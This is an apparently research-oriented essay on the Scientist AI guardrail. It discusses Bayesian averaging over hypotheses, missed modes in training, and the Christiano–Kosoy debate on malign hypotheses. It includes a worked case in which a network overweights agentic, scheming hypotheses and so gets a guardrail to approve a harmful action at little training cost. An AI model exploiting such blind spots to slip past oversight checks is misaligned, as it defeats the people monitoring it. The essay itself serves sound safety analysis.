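In the bridge town, the Explainer might propose "the inspector takes bribes". A perfect Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.6. It gives the second bridge a 0.4 chance of staying sound if the statement is true and a 0.75 chance if it is false. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.54, as before. If the Explainer proposes "the gauge is faulty" instead, the average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.525, which is also 0.54.

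So if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, the choice of statements doesn't affect the average. But the Explainer is needed mainly because a network's quick answers are often inconsistent. Suppose the Predictor tends to fail to account for bribery unless the question mentions it, and gives the second bridge a 0.7 chance. Proposing the bribery statement would correct this to 0.54, while proposing only the faulty gauge might leave the answer near 0.7. A skewed Explainer can therefore change the effective weights by leaving out a statement.

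Bengio and colleagues guard against one kind of omission. Whenever the question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. If the inspector wrote that the bridge is sound, the Explainer must include "the bridge is sound", but it doesn't have to include anything about bribes.

A skewed proposer would distort the result more in a design that averaged complete hypotheses with equal weight, because how often it produced each hypothesis would determine that hypothesis's share of the average. If it produced the bribery hypothesis 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time, the average would be about 0.72. Statisticians correct for this by weighting each draw by its posterior mass divided by the probability that the proposer would produce it, so each bribery draw gets a weight of six. This works over many draws, but a set of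 20 would contain no bribery draw 12% of the time, and no correction can add a hypothesis that the proposer never produces.

### Hypotheses that training never finds

An amortised predictor is a network that is trained to output the posterior average directly, so it doesn't need to draw hypotheses for each question. This moves most of the computation into training. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues prefer this approach to older sampling methods, which can be very slow and inaccurate when good hypotheses lie in separate groups.

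Training the network that generates theories for the world model poses a similar difficulty. A language model learns from examples of the text it should produce, but nobody has examples drawn from the posterior over theories. Developers can score a theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, but only after it has been proposed. Training can then compare the theories tried so far, and the network has to extrapolate from them to where other good ones might be.

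Training can miss an entire mode, a group of neighbouring theories with high posterior mass. Bengio and colleagues compare finding every mode to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can find new mountains through reasoning or luck, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot on the map.

If training misses some honest hypotheses, agentic ones get a larger share of the remaining posterior mass. When the missed hypotheses hold a share m of the mass and training finds everything else, the agentic share rises from e to e / (1 − m). If e is 1%, the agentic share rises to 2% when the missed hypotheses hold half the mass, 10% when they hold 90%, and 50% when they hold 98%.

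Training could also miss the agentic hypotheses, which would lower their share. A hypothesis that starts from the laws of another universe seems hard to find by trial and error. A hypothesis like the simulator's, which adds a schemer to an honest theory, should be easier to find, but probably only after training has found the honest theory. This is some reason to hope that training misses more agentic mass than honest mass, though nobody has measured either.

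Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate, so that it at least doesn't miss anything people have already thought of. For smaller errors, where training has found the right mode but not its exact shape, they suggest estimating the size of the error and using a stricter threshold. An error estimate based on known theories may be no larger when an important theory is missing, so this is a weak defence against missed modes. They also note that researchers have tried these training methods only on specialised theories, short enough for much smaller networks than leading AI systems use.

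### Does gradient descent pick one hypothesis?

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its error. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano says that searching for a neural network feels analogous to searching for the most probable hypothesis. If he is right, the protection that averaging provides disappears, because the one hypothesis that training finds might be agentic.

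Kosoy replies that an efficient algorithm could consider several hypotheses without running them all. Christiano asks whether anybody knows how to write such an algorithm. He adds that the malign hypothesis may have an easier task, because it considers a short list of possibilities and doesn't have to keep a distribution broad enough to find them all.

One of Kosoy's several ideas is to test each prediction separately. Developers would train a second network to make the opposite prediction, then compare how long the two networks took to train or how large their internal numbers became. If the second network were almost as easy to train, the data would not have settled the question. This would take a lot of compute because each prediction needs a new training run. Kosoy also says that at present she "can only speculate about neural networks".

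Christiano's comparison is right that gradient descent's search ends with a single network, but one network can compute an average over many hypotheses about its data. For example, a network could be trained on the records of 1,000 towns where the first bridge cracked. The inspector is honest in 200 of them, bribed in 600 and using a faulty gauge in 200, but the records don't show which. The second bridge stays sound in about 540 towns, so the prediction with the lowest log loss is 0.54, the posterior average. A network that used only the bribery hypothesis would predict 0.4, and its log loss would be about 0.06 bits higher per town.

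Ordinary training rewards averaging here because the explanation varies from town to town, and the weights come from how often each explanation is true. But the answer to whether the entire dataset comes from a simulation is the same for every record. If the honest and agentic hypotheses fit all the records equally well, ordinary training lets a network adopt either one, so the Scientist AI's Bayesian objective has to supply the weights.

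### Comparing networks with exact averages

Nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that this makes it impossible to tell from ordinary text whether a network is computing a Bayesian average or using learned rules of thumb. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data, for which they can calculate the exact average.

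Feder and Urbanke's *Learning Source Structure* (2026) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence came from a random source with newly drawn hidden settings. The exact average was calculated from the possible kinds of source and how common each was, without the settings for the current sequence.

In the simplest test, Feder and Urbanke compared two transformers, one trained on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time and the other on coins with every possible bias. Over 256 predictions on coins of the first kind, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact averages under the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits, so the first transformer gained almost exactly the advantage that its prior gives an exact average.

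In another test, which is closer to weighing rival explanations, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, with no label showing which. The exact predictor averaged over all three families, weighting each by its posterior probability. After four symbols, the larger transformers' predictions were on average within about 0.005 bits of the exact predictor's in one run and 0.003 bits in the other.

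Harder hypotheses needed larger networks. In one task, each symbol stood for a pair of independent parts, under a secret code that changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian average lost 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor given all the settings. Transformers with eight layers and extra training lost 0.040. Two-layer transformers lost about 0.14, slightly more than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian average that did not account for the pairs. A network that is too small may therefore behave as if it were averaging without the right group of hypotheses.

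Feder and Urbanke also tested cases where the true hypothesis is missing. They trained transformers on pairs with a fixed code, then scrambled the symbols so that no source in the training family fitted. In the harder version, the exact average still had a loss of 2.299 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer had a loss of 2.309. More data didn't help either, because neither put any weight on the true source.

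Two other studies support the idea that transformers can average. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) mixed two and then three families of curve-fitting problems, and the transformer's errors closely followed those of the exact average as it received more examples. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depended on one or more earlier symbols. It explains their output as a mixture weighted by posterior mass, with a penalty that grows with the number of possible contexts. With ten symbols, there are ten contexts if the next symbol depends on one earlier symbol and 100 if it depends on two. The mixture therefore favours the simpler source until the data clearly support the more complex one, even though nobody programmed in a preference for simplicity.

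This mildly supports the view that agentic hypotheses require extra bits. But the penalty in that experiment applies to sources with more settings to learn, and a schemer that evolves from simple rules might have very few.

### Language models are less consistent

Large language models fail some tests that an exact average would pass. If the order of a set of examples carries no information, shuffling them should not change the prediction. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that shuffling can change a language model's next-token probabilities, and concludes that present models can't be exact posterior averages. It proposes measuring, in bits, how far a model's predictions are from those of a chosen Bayesian average, instead of asking whether the model is Bayesian.

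Falck and colleagues used artificial data in the tests where language models' predictions failed to stay steady on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers kept in the context. Averaged over many such runs, the probabilities of the options drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift.

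*Position* (2025) found a similar pattern in prior-fitted networks, which developers train to output the posterior average for a chosen prior. These are real amortised predictors, though for much narrower problems than the Scientist AI would face. When the networks were fed their own samples, their predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few steps and then stayed steady.

A guardrail usually answers a question only once, so it would use the model's first answer, before the probabilities have had a chance to settle. Steady probabilities are also necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating, as Kim and colleagues note. A model could pass every test of this kind while giving an agentic hypothesis 90% probability, because the tests check how the probabilities change, not whether they are right.

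None of these experiments included an agentic hypothesis, but a simple experiment could. Researchers could add a fourth family to the mixture used by Feder and Urbanke, making up 1% of the training sequences. Its sequences would copy one of the other families until a rare marker appeared, then continue with a symbol the researchers had chosen. The exact average would give the fourth family a known weight at the marker, and the experiment would show whether the transformer gave it more. This would still test only a hypothesis that varies from sequence to sequence, and the "agent" would be a fixed rule.

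### When the network departs from the posterior

Even if the posterior is safe, training might produce a network that departs from it dangerously. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never answering.

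They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's internal numbers are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

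After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C times what it was before, so it is at most C × R. The overall chance is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each band, so it can't be larger than C × R either. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality, but they assume that a finite C exists and argue only informally that C and R are small. They argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors, which random predictors rarely make. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

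They say neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random networks almost never have low loss, so sampling them reveals little about the bands where trained networks end up.

An appendix gives a more detailed bound. Within one band, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most

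exp(K + S + ln N − dΨ).

d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how much rarer each extra dimension makes harmful patterns of error. N is the number of such patterns. S accounts for a starting distribution that favours danger, and K accounts for accidental links between danger and the signals that guide training. Since d is enormous, the bound is tiny unless Ψ is close to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Ψ can be very small if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss.

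Training seems to barely penalize a network for giving an agentic hypothesis too much weight. Suppose agentic hypotheses hold 1% of the posterior mass and assign zero probability to a harm that the honest hypotheses put at 5%. The posterior average is 4.95%. A network that mistakenly gives the agentic hypotheses 70% of the weight would report 1.5%, and a guardrail with a 2% threshold would approve the action. This error adds only 0.036 bits of log loss on each such question. If one training question in 1,000 is of this kind, the average loss rises by less than 0.00004 bits, far less than the gap of about 0.002 bits between the best transformers and the exact average in the secret-code task.

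Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training, which would increase the loss from this error. If one question in ten were of this kind, the average loss would rise by 0.0036 bits. They also say their theorem covers the failure of overweighting a hidden malicious agent. The inequality does cover it, but the argument that R is small seems weaker here than for scattered errors. A single mistaken weight inside the network can produce thousands of wrong answers, which are already coordinated because one agent chose them all.

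The theorem also defines which predictors are dangerous using the posterior's own probabilities, so a network that exactly copied a posterior dominated by agentic denials would count as safe.
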